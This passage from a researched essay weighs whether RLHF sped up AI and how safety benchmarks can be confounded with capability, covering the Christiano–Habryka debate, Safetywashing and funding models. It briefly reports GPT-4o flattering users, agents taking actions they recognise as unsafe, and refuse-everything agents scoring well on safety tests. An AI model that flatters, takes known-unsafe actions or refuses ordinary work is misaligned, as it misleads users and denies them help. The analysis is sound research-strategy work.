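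Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to support Habryka. It called itself Sydney and became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. One participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Another reply suggested that RLHF makes good answers only slightly better but does more to prevent terrible ones. This would explain why the difference in average test scores was small, though a company with a reputation to protect might see a large one.

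Christiano was sure that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it was commercially important. He said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have listened if people had warned him strongly enough. He also argued that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the roughly two and a half years between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

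Habryka also recalled that people had earlier defended working on RLHF partly by saying that nobody else was likely to do it. Christiano said he had always expected others to do it eventually, and that doing it sooner was valuable because safety researchers could then start on the next problem. Both claims can be true. But if safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, companies also got it two years early, and whether safety gained overall depends on who made better use of the time. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up safety work did not go well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers for a human judge, to become interesting with a smaller model, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

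Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models until a later product surprised them, and investment would then have risen more suddenly. He called this an overhang, and thought it would cancel most of the benefit of the delay in investment. He also thought that most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so gradual progress is better for them than a sudden jump.

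The overhang argument is plausible for public attention, which can catch up in a week. It is weaker for things that take years, such as building data centres and training engineers. If investors had become interested later, they could have spent faster, but probably not fast enough to make up for all the lost time.

**How much can a small group speed up a large field?** Christiano generally expects safety researchers to contribute a small part of total progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher adds less than the last. This argument is reasonable for a typical safety project, but it is weak evidence about RLHF, which people discuss because it was unusually useful. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can outweigh the general argument, but he thinks critics mostly haven't looked at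 those details realistically. Habryka said he had been arguing from the details for two years.

### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka's $10 billion figure sounded absurd to Christiano at first, partly because they meant different things by investment. Habryka counted everything that large technology companies spend on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well new products did. New products would then be responsible for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that. He thought this was plausible for by far the biggest AI product in years.

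Christiano then agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring AI with human-level general abilities forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go to companies trying to build very powerful AI, so it would matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he estimated the effect at 8 to 16 weeks.

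| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |
| Implied speed-up from RLHF through ChatGPT | Probably days | At least 4 to 8 weeks |

The last row follows from the other two, and neither of them stated it in this form.

Christiano later added a footnote to his post with what he called a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He also said that this was in some sense a big acceleration. The estimate covers only his own work, so it doesn't contradict a larger estimate for RLHF as a whole.

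Christiano also thought that people who blame RLHF had missed a stronger argument that researchers motivated by safety had done harm. These researchers had helped to train large language models in the first place.

Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't shown people how good language models were, GPT-4 probably would have. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the public reaction forward by 15 weeks at most. It would have brought dangerous systems forward by less than that, unless the early start had some lasting effect of its own. Habryka's estimate is close to this rough limit. However, most people used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and without a popular chatbot the reaction might have been slower.

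### What later events show

Christiano's claim about supervised fine-tuning has held up fairly well. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. The two models had different pretraining, so this was not a clean comparison of training methods. Zhou and colleagues also warned that their model was less robust than a commercial product. Still, the result suggests that a company without RLHF could have built an impressive chatbot.

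InstructGPT's 73% preference rate over supervised fine-tuning may exaggerate the difference RLHF made, because the supervised model learned only from the example answers, while InstructGPT also learned from a large set of rankings and used about twelve times as much computation for fine-tuning. A company without RLHF could have spent the same money on more and better examples. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to make an equal-cost comparison for summaries but couldn't afford it.

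The evidence is mixed on whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, so Habryka was wrong that only OpenAI and Anthropic had the method working. But one of Sparrow's senior researchers was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, so Sparrow doesn't show that DeepMind would have developed the method without OpenAI. Better evidence comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who cite other groups that were already training translation, dialogue and summarisation systems on human judgements in 2018 and 2019. The idea was clearly available, and somebody would probably have tried it on a large model within a few years, but we can't tell from this whether the delay would have been six months or three years.

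Since late 2024, much of the improvement in AI reasoning has come from a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which a computer program checks the answers. The program can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code to see whether it works. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no human ratings, and raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then used human preferences in training R1, the version it released, to make that model more helpful and less harmful.

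RLHF seems to have a narrower role now, shaping a model's manner and refusals, while training on automatically checked answers does more to improve its reasoning. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF doesn't add much to the abilities that matter most for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains to techniques applied after pretraining, but most of those gains shouldn't be credited to RLHF.

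But RLHF may have made the newer method easier to develop. Christiano recalls that OpenAI's team had to build a lot of infrastructure to train language models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of the one used for InstructGPT, with a similar penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The newer method could also have grown out of work on translation, where researchers had been using reinforcement learning with automatic scores since at least 2015. If RLHF brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, its effect was larger than anything Christiano or Habryka estimated from ChatGPT's launch, and neither had this possibility in mind.

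RLHF's limits as a safety method have become easier to see. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with their bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Christiano and others had expected from the start that training on people's approval would reward whatever looks good to them, and this is a mild example. It also supports Christiano's argument that researchers learn more about such failures once somebody has built the system.

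RLHF has probably done more so far to make AI useful than to protect people from a catastrophe. The gain in usefulness was large and immediate, while the main safety benefit depends on follow-up methods that arrived later than Christiano had hoped. Whether RLHF was harmful overall also depends on how much it accelerated AI. A modest improvement in researchers' ability to supervise powerful AI could easily outweigh an acceleration of a few days, but the improvement would have to be much larger to outweigh one of several months.

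### Could a roadmap in 2017 have foreseen this?

A roadmap written in 2017 could have predicted that RLHF would be commercially useful, because its inventors said it would be. By 2018, Leike and colleagues had named software engineering as a possible use and treated low cost as a requirement. But nobody in 2017 could have confidently predicted that the first big product would be a chatbot, or that it would appear five years later. Google researchers published the transformer in the same month as the first RLHF paper. When Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF that summer on an older kind of language model, the results weren't promising enough to continue.

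RLHF was so valuable in 2022 because pretraining had given models a lot of knowledge that was hard to get at. Anyone writing a roadmap in 2017 would have had to foresee GPT-3 to predict this.

By September 2020, the outcome was much easier to predict, because GPT-3 existed and Stiennon and colleagues had shown that a small model trained with human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it. They considered the wider effects of their work in some detail, including job losses and the risk that people would use RLHF to make models more manipulative, but they didn't discuss whether the method might speed up the development of powerful AI. Habryka says he was warning people about RLHF's commercial effects from about 2021. If a roadmap's authors had been required to reconsider by-products every year or two, they could have raised the question in time, even if they had missed it in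 the original version.

A roadmap might also have helped researchers notice the problem with the follow-up work. Suppose they had planned to accept RLHF's side effects because they expected debate to start working with models of a certain size. When OpenAI reached that size and debate still didn't work, they would have had a reason to ask whether to wait before refining RLHF for commercial use. Christiano now finds the most convincing argument against the impact of his work to be that he could have concentrated on methods that worked with small models and left RLHF until others needed it.

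It is less clear what the researchers should have done if they had been warned. Ouyang and colleagues explain that developers may not adopt an alignment method if it makes their models worse. A roadmap that ruled out any method with commercial value would therefore have ruled out most methods that companies would use. Withholding publication might have slowed other companies, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from using RLHF in its own products.

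Most of the acceleration that Christiano and Habryka argued about came from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Christiano said it was reasonable to consider this decision really destructive. Anthropic had a similar assistant months earlier and kept it private. A roadmap would have made a difference only if it had included a rule about when to release a product and OpenAI's managers had followed it. Christiano left the company at the start of 2021, almost two years before the launch, so any stopping conditions he had set himself in 2017 would no longer have bound anyone there.

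## Can the balance between safety and capabilities be measured?

Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF after ChatGPT had come out, and they relied mostly on guesses. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed that safety researchers measure how their work affects capabilities. Researchers testing a new safety method would report both how much it improves a safety metric and how much it changes the model's performance on ordinary tests, such as recognising objects in photographs or playing Atari games. The method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it makes models safer than ordinary progress in capabilities would have made them.

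One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the detection score just by building a more accurate model. Other methods raise the score with little effect on accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for these.

They also call the balance a "safety-capabilities ratio", but nobody could calculate it as an actual ratio. We don't know how many points of accuracy a point of anomaly detection is worth, and for a method with no effect on capabilities, we would have to divide by zero. More practically, they advise cautious researchers to try to leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

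Researchers need to separate the parts of a safety goal before they measure it. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly but states 90% confidence in every answer. More training data might raise the number of correct answers to 75, which would make the model more capable. Training it to state 60% confidence instead would improve its calibration without adding any correct answers, and users would know to check its answers. Honesty is separate from both, because a dishonest model's statements conflict with what it holds to be true. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

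### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", for researchers to complete about their own papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work might affect future AI systems, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for clarifications.

In the part about the balance, researchers explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and describe one way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. They then tick a box for each of these statements that applies:

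- The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- It helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or carrying out clear instructions.
- It concerns an ability that general intelligence or education predicts well in people.
- It improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of improving them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the sheet for five papers as examples. One was a well-known paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, in which an image model learns from pictures altered to fool it. They wrote that the method clearly doesn't advance capabilities, because it makes models less accurate on normal pictures and more expensive to train. They noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they left the box for general goals blank because this was not part of Madry's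 paper.

Another sheet was for a paper of their own. With several colleagues, they had labelled the actions in 25 text adventure games as moral or immoral, to test whether AI agents could play without behaving badly. The team changed a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently and the experiments could finish in a reasonable time. They acknowledge in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". But they again left blank the box for general goals, which mentions efficiency, explaining that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered similar speedups.

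Both explanations are reasonable, and the second rightly focuses on counterfactual acceleration. But an author who follows both has very little to tick. She can leave out her own contribution to capabilities if she thinks it is small, and larger contributions if other people made them using her method. Safety research usually speeds up capabilities in this second way.

So the questionnaire doesn't constrain an author who wants to publish. Nobody has to check the answers, and no combination of ticks counts as failing. It may still be worth completing, because it could prompt an author to leave a useful trick out of a paper, and the written answers give critics something to examine. The sheet for the adventure games, for example, contains both the admission and the blank box.

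### Comparing safety tests with capability tests

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of judgement with a calculation. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting improved capabilities as progress on safety. They looked for safety benchmarks (standard tests) that make this easy because more capable models score better on them anyway. Hendrycks was one of the researchers, so the paper isn't an independent check on his earlier proposal.

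Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests, which covered mathematics, medicine and common sense among other things, and 26 chat models.
2. Rescale the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This stops a test with a wide range of scores from dominating.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score.
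4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

Here is an example with five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 50 |
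| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 35 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 55 | 40 |

The average knowledge score is 60 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so model E is 20/14.1 = 1.41 standard deviations above average. It is equally far above average in mathematics. With two tests whose scores tend to rise together, the principal component gives them equal weights of 0.71, so E's capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.41) = 2.0. With 12 tests the weights usually differ, and a computer calculates them.

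The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that D and E have swapped places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting attacks, the sum is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but this wouldn't help the model resist attacks.

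### What Ren and colleagues found

The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 tests, so a single number summarises those results fairly well. The average correlation between pairs of capability tests was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues therefore considered a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to be mostly another capability test, and they treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

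| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Hard questions used in research on supervising very capable AI (QuALITY, GPQA) | 0.89, 0.78 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Older tests with deliberately misleading text (ANLI, AdvGLUE) | 0.82, 0.66 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
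| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards (three kinds of attack) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Ren and colleagues found similar results when they looked at the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could estimate it.

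TruthfulQA confirms the worry of 2022. Its designers wanted to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, but more capable models score higher because they know more of the right answers. Similarly, in the ethics results, more capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour cautiously, since they tested only a few benchmarks of each kind.

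The weapons results come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that a model does better by knowing less, so we should expect a strong negative correlation with capabilities. The correlation still matters because it means that a model can become more useful to a terrorist as it becomes more truthful.

**A choice of metric can hide the problem.** A common way to score a model's confidence is the Brier score, the average squared gap between its stated confidence and what happened (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). If a model always states confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, its score is

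(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that says 60% and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and scores 0.24. Another that says 70% and is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, but it scores 0.13 and appears to be better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric that uses only the calibration part had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues still think the Brier score may be useful for comparing calibration techniques on one model.

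Ren and colleagues also describe a company using the wrong test. The bias benchmark BBQ has one half with ambiguous questions and another in which the text contains the answer. Its designers included the second half only as a comparison, and scores on it correlate with capability at 0.77. They say Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported better performance on that half as a safety result.

### What the correlation can't tell a funder

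These numbers compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of a research project. Suppose a new technique adds ten points to the truthfulness of all five models in the example and changes nothing else. The models stay in the same order and the correlation is still 0.9, so a funder who relied on it would turn down a project that improved only safety. Now suppose a team working on resistance to attacks happens to discover a much cheaper way to train models. The correlation for its benchmark is still −0.3, so the project looks harmless even though it advanced capabilities.

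A researcher can measure a method's effect by testing the same model before and after applying it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Ren and colleagues don't expect this practice to last where a popular benchmark closely follows capability, because people will be under pressure to raise the score by using a more capable model. They give the example of research on recognising damaged images, where early metrics corrected for a model's general accuracy but later researchers stopped using them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks on which more capable models don't automatically do better, but a much weaker reason to judge individual projects by how closely their benchmark correlates with capability.

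Testing before and after also has a serious gap. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so it would have passed this test easily. But the speed-up that Christiano and Habryka argued about came through investment and competition, which no test of a single model can measure. The questionnaire handles this case better, despite its weaknesses. Its list of general goals includes both helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues would have had to tick that box if they had answered honestly.

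A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark important either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test of whether a model's answers contain an even number of words would probably have a correlation near zero, but passing it wouldn't make models safer. A high correlation is ambiguous. It may mean that progress in capabilities will solve the problem, in which case safety researchers should work on something else, or it may mean only that the benchmark measures the problem poorly. If a test of truthfulness mostly measures accuracy, a rising score is weak evidence that models are becoming more honest.

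The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about zero to about 0.7. The range would be that wide even if the models were independent, which they aren't, since several come from the same developers. The 0.4 cutoff can therefore separate extreme cases such as 0.89 and −0.43, but it can't reliably separate 0.35 from 0.45.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

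The chat models in *Safetywashing* included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which came out in early 2024 and are now far behind the best systems. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full study with models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures in the table are best read as a record of older models. Several narrower studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of the original study.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this balance. It tested whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents could stand in for one another. Across seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off between them. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and the apparent trade-off disappeared. The three benchmarks with broad coverage also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could look safe or unsafe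 depending on which one it reported.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability ranked models in much the same order, but tests with the same safety label often didn't. For refusals, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests were frequently close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" can cover several separate problems, so these results don't necessarily mean that the tests are bad.

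The balance between safety and capabilities is hard to reduce to a single measure. Capability tests mostly agree, so one score can summarize them, while safety has no equally good score. Researchers can test whether a method improves resistance to jailbreaks without improving mathematical ability, but they can't yet measure its overall effect on safety with one number.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives some newer support to the view that safety and capability can improve separately. It concludes that the two improve together only partly, and reports that training aimed at safe behaviour left agents much less vulnerable than general progress in capabilities would have. The training result is better evidence for the 2022 proposal than a correlation between models, because it concerns the effect of a safety method.

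Other findings resemble the negative correlations in the table. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Agents also sometimes recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway, which fits the gap between ethical knowledge and ethical behaviour described earlier. But the same review classifies 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks as measuring safety only. An agent that refuses to do anything could do well on such a test, so researchers need to measure its usefulness separately.

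*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings. It recommends that designers use established risk management methods, map what they can and can't measure, and develop better probability estimates. If a safety benchmark is a poor guide to danger, knowing how its scores correlate with capability can't make up for that.

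### A funding rule with a threshold

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) bases a rule for giving grants on the correlation. It proposes a regulator that would help AI companies share computers and data, charge them for the harm that the resulting speed-up is expected to cause (a Pigouvian tax), and spend the money on alignment research. Some of this research will inevitably improve capabilities too, and the paper uses a mathematical model to calculate how much of this leakage the scheme can tolerate.

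Let ρ be the fraction of the money that ends up advancing capabilities. In the model, safety research and the leading company are in a race. Safety research has to reach a sufficient level before the company's system becomes valuable enough that competition leads the company to deploy it. Safety research can win only if ρ is below

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Γ is how far the leading company is from that point, on a logarithmic scale.
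- L is how much safety progress is still needed.
- τ is how long companies work on safety before deployment.
- α is how much safety progress the money buys.
- κ is how strongly leaked money speeds up capabilities.

If τΓα and Lκ are both 2, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Compared with a programme that has no leakage, one with ρ = 0.25 needs twice as much money to win the race, and one with ρ = 0.4 needs five times as much. At 0.5 or above, no amount of money is enough, because each grant helps the company at least as much as it helps safety research. If the leading company is half as far from deployment, τΓα falls to 1 and the threshold falls to 1/3. A project that was acceptable when dangerous systems were far off may therefore be unacceptable later, even if its side effects haven't changed.

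The result assumes that companies make deals through the regulator at a steady minimum rate, and that the first company to deploy gains more than the one that follows. It also assumes that the fee and the effectiveness of safety spending stay fixed, so the hundredth grant speeds up safety research as much as the first. Finally, it assumes that the money divides into separate parts, one that helps safety and one that helps capabilities, though in practice a single discovery may help both.

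The simple version of the model also assumes that safety research has always moved at its current speed. In a stricter version, safety builds up gradually, and quadrupling a large budget only halves the time that safety research needs. But if any of the money leaks into capabilities, quadrupling a very large budget cuts the time until deployment to about a quarter. Past a certain point, spending more on safety makes it harder for safety research to finish before deployment, even when ρ is well below the threshold.

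Kapelko proposes that the regulator fund only projects whose measured ρ is below a chosen limit, with a safety margin. However, the model is theoretical and has no data behind it. Nobody knows the values of α, κ or L, so nobody can calculate the threshold for real AI research.

Measuring ρ is an even bigger problem. Kapelko takes it from the method in *Safetywashing*, but a benchmark's correlation with capability is not the fraction of a grant that speeds up capabilities. TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the money for research on truthfulness speeds up capabilities. The correlation can also be negative, which makes no sense for a fraction of a budget.

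Kapelko accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that researchers have no agreed way to tell which interpretability work is safe to fund, but argues that funders don't measure leakage at all today, so even a weak filter would at worst leave them with the projects they already support. This may be true of a filter that lets nearly everything through, but a strict filter could make things worse. It would reject honesty research whenever the available benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, and it would approve work on resisting attacks even if that work also produced a cheaper way to train models.

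## When do possible catastrophic side benefits justify demanding a roadmap?

Funders have to choose between safety projects even though nobody can measure how much each will advance capabilities. They can at least work out how harmful a speed-up would have to be to justify demanding a roadmap.

### An invented example

Suppose a team applies for money to study how neural networks form plans. All the numbers in this example are invented. The funder guesses that the project has:

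- a 5% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points
- a 2% chance of making dangerous AI arrive 30 days sooner
- a 0.5% chance of making it arrive 365 days sooner

The funder can let the team explore freely or demand a roadmap. With a roadmap, the team would avoid the work that might bring dangerous AI a year closer. But it would also pass up some promising unexpected leads, which would halve its chance of success.

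If the team explores freely, the expected safety gain is 5% of 0.1 points, or 0.005 points. The expected speed-up is 2% of 30 days plus 0.5% of 365 days, or 2.425 days. With a roadmap, the expected gain falls to 0.0025 points and the expected speed-up to 0.6 days. Let v be the number of percentage points that each day of speed-up adds to the risk of catastrophe. The net gains are then

open exploration: 0.005 − 2.425v

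roadmap: 0.0025 − 0.6v

| Risk added by each day of speed-up (points) | Net gain from open exploration | Net gain with a roadmap | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0045 | 0.0024 | Open exploration |
| 0.002 | 0.00015 | 0.0013 | Roadmap |
| 0.005 | −0.0071 | −0.0005 | Reject the project |

The two options are equally good when 1.825v = 0.0025, or when v is about 0.0014 points a day. The roadmap gives up 0.0025 points of expected safety to avoid a 1-in-200 chance of losing a year, so it is worthwhile only if losing a year would add more than half a point to the risk.

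If a day is worth more than about 0.0042 points, the project does harm on average even with a roadmap, and the funder should turn it down. So the roadmap is the best choice only if a day is worth between 0.0014 and 0.0042 points. The top of that range is three times the bottom, and people who work on AI safety disagree about the value of a day by much more than that.

The answer also depends heavily on the small chance of a large speed-up. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the roadmap would never be the best choice. Up to about 0.0052 points a day, open exploration would be better, and beyond that the project would be harmful with or without a roadmap. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance. A one-year speed-up would be more than three times the top of Habryka's estimate for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, which was 8 to 16 weeks.

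### Unplanned safety gains

The example so far is biased against open exploration because it includes only harmful surprises. Research with one aim often produces knowledge that is useful for another, and some of that knowledge could make AI safer. Suppose the team also has a 1% chance of an unplanned discovery that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points. This adds 0.002 points to the expected gain from open exploration. How much this affects the choice depends on how many of these discoveries the team could still make with a roadmap.

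| Unplanned safety gains that survive the roadmap | Break-even (points a day) | Open exploration at 0.002 points a day | Roadmap at 0.002 points a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0033 |
| Half | 0.0019 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 |
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |

In general, a roadmap is better than open exploration when

v × D > L

where D is the expected number of days of speed-up that it prevents and L is the expected safety gain that it gives up, planned or not. The break-even is L/D. In the last row of the table, L is 0.0025 + 0.002 and D is 1.825, which gives about 0.0025 points a day.

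An unexpected discovery may also be both harmful and helpful. Working out how neural networks learn, for example, might make AI much safer and also much cheaper to train. At 0.002 points a day, losing a year adds 0.73 points to the risk, so the discovery would be worth having if it cut the risk by more than that. A roadmap that steered the team away from it would then be a mistake, even though it did what the funder wanted.

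### What is a day worth?

The harm from losing a day depends on what people would have done with it. Christiano doesn't think that bringing forward the public reaction to ChatGPT by a week did major harm, partly because people weren't doing much in a typical week of 2018 to reduce the risks of AI.

Soares thinks losing time does much more harm, because some research has to happen in sequence. In a toy model, he supposes that aligning a very powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a two-year speed-up is fatal because it leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it comes with all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

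He expects that many people can share the work of observing current models, while theoretical work is more sequential. In some sciences, a generation had to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone could find better ones. He therefore rejects the common defence that a safety project advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. Such a project may use up time that theorists can't replace on work that a large group could have done quickly later.

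In Soares's model, losing a day matters only if it makes powerful AI arrive before researchers finish the slow work, so most days are worth nothing and a few are worth a great deal. Nobody knows the arrival date, so a funder has to average over the possibilities. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive on any day of a 20-year period, researchers will finish at some point within that period, and finishing in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. The period has 7,300 days, so each day is worth 10/7,300, or about 0.0014 points, which is also the break-even in the invented example. If finishing in time would cut the risk by 50 points, each day would be worth about 0.007 points.

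This calculation works only if researchers have some chance of finishing in time. If powerful AI is certain to arrive within ten years, a 25-year piece of research will be too late, and losing another day makes no difference. Soares thinks powerful AI is probably less than decades away. But he also thinks that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because there was more time than he expects, so the cases with more time are the ones where saving a day could help.

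As in his defence of RLHF, Christiano puts more weight on the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous. In 2023 he guessed that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. He also thought faster progress now leads to slower progress later. Companies need time to build computers, raise money and train engineers, so making AI look a year more advanced might bring powerful AI only half a year closer.

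He gave an example in which people lose a year now and get half a year back later, but these effects cancel out because later years are twice as valuable. That makes v zero, so there is no reason to pay for a roadmap. If later years are only one and a half times as valuable, the net loss is a quarter of an early year. A funder who had counted 0.002 points for each day should then count 0.0005, which makes open exploration the better choice.

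Christiano thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, but less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the slower progress later. Another researcher replied with preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, which suggested that a large advance doesn't change the rate of later progress. If so, progress wouldn't slow down later to make up for the lost half year.

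Christiano's argument also becomes less reassuring as AI improves. If the days just before AI becomes dangerous are the valuable ones, a speed-up in 2026 does more harm than the same speed-up in 2023, and less time remains to make up for any of that harm.

An extra day would also be worth little if alignment research could only advance as fast as AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. Alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they may also need AI systems to help with the research. Slowing AI down would therefore slow alignment research too.

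This is plausible for experiments on the newest models, but much less so for the sequential theory Soares has in mind, or for passing laws and setting up institutions, which take time whatever AI systems can do.

The AI company Conjecture takes the opposite view of small speed-ups in its reply to Christiano, *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It argues that AI progress looks exponential for a while, so a small early step can have large consequences later and make a catastrophe arrive significantly earlier.

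A small, one-time increase in AI capability brings later advances forward only slightly. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1%, AI reaches every later level about five days sooner. That lead stays at five days even as the difference in capability grows. The discovery would matter more if it made AI improve faster from then on, for example by attracting investors. A growth rate 1% higher would bring a level that was ten years away forward by about 36 days.

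Conjecture's other, stronger point is that small speed-ups can add up to a large one if every alignment researcher ignores them for being small. Counting each project's expected days of speed-up against it, as in the invented example, avoids this mistake.

### An estimate from an economic model

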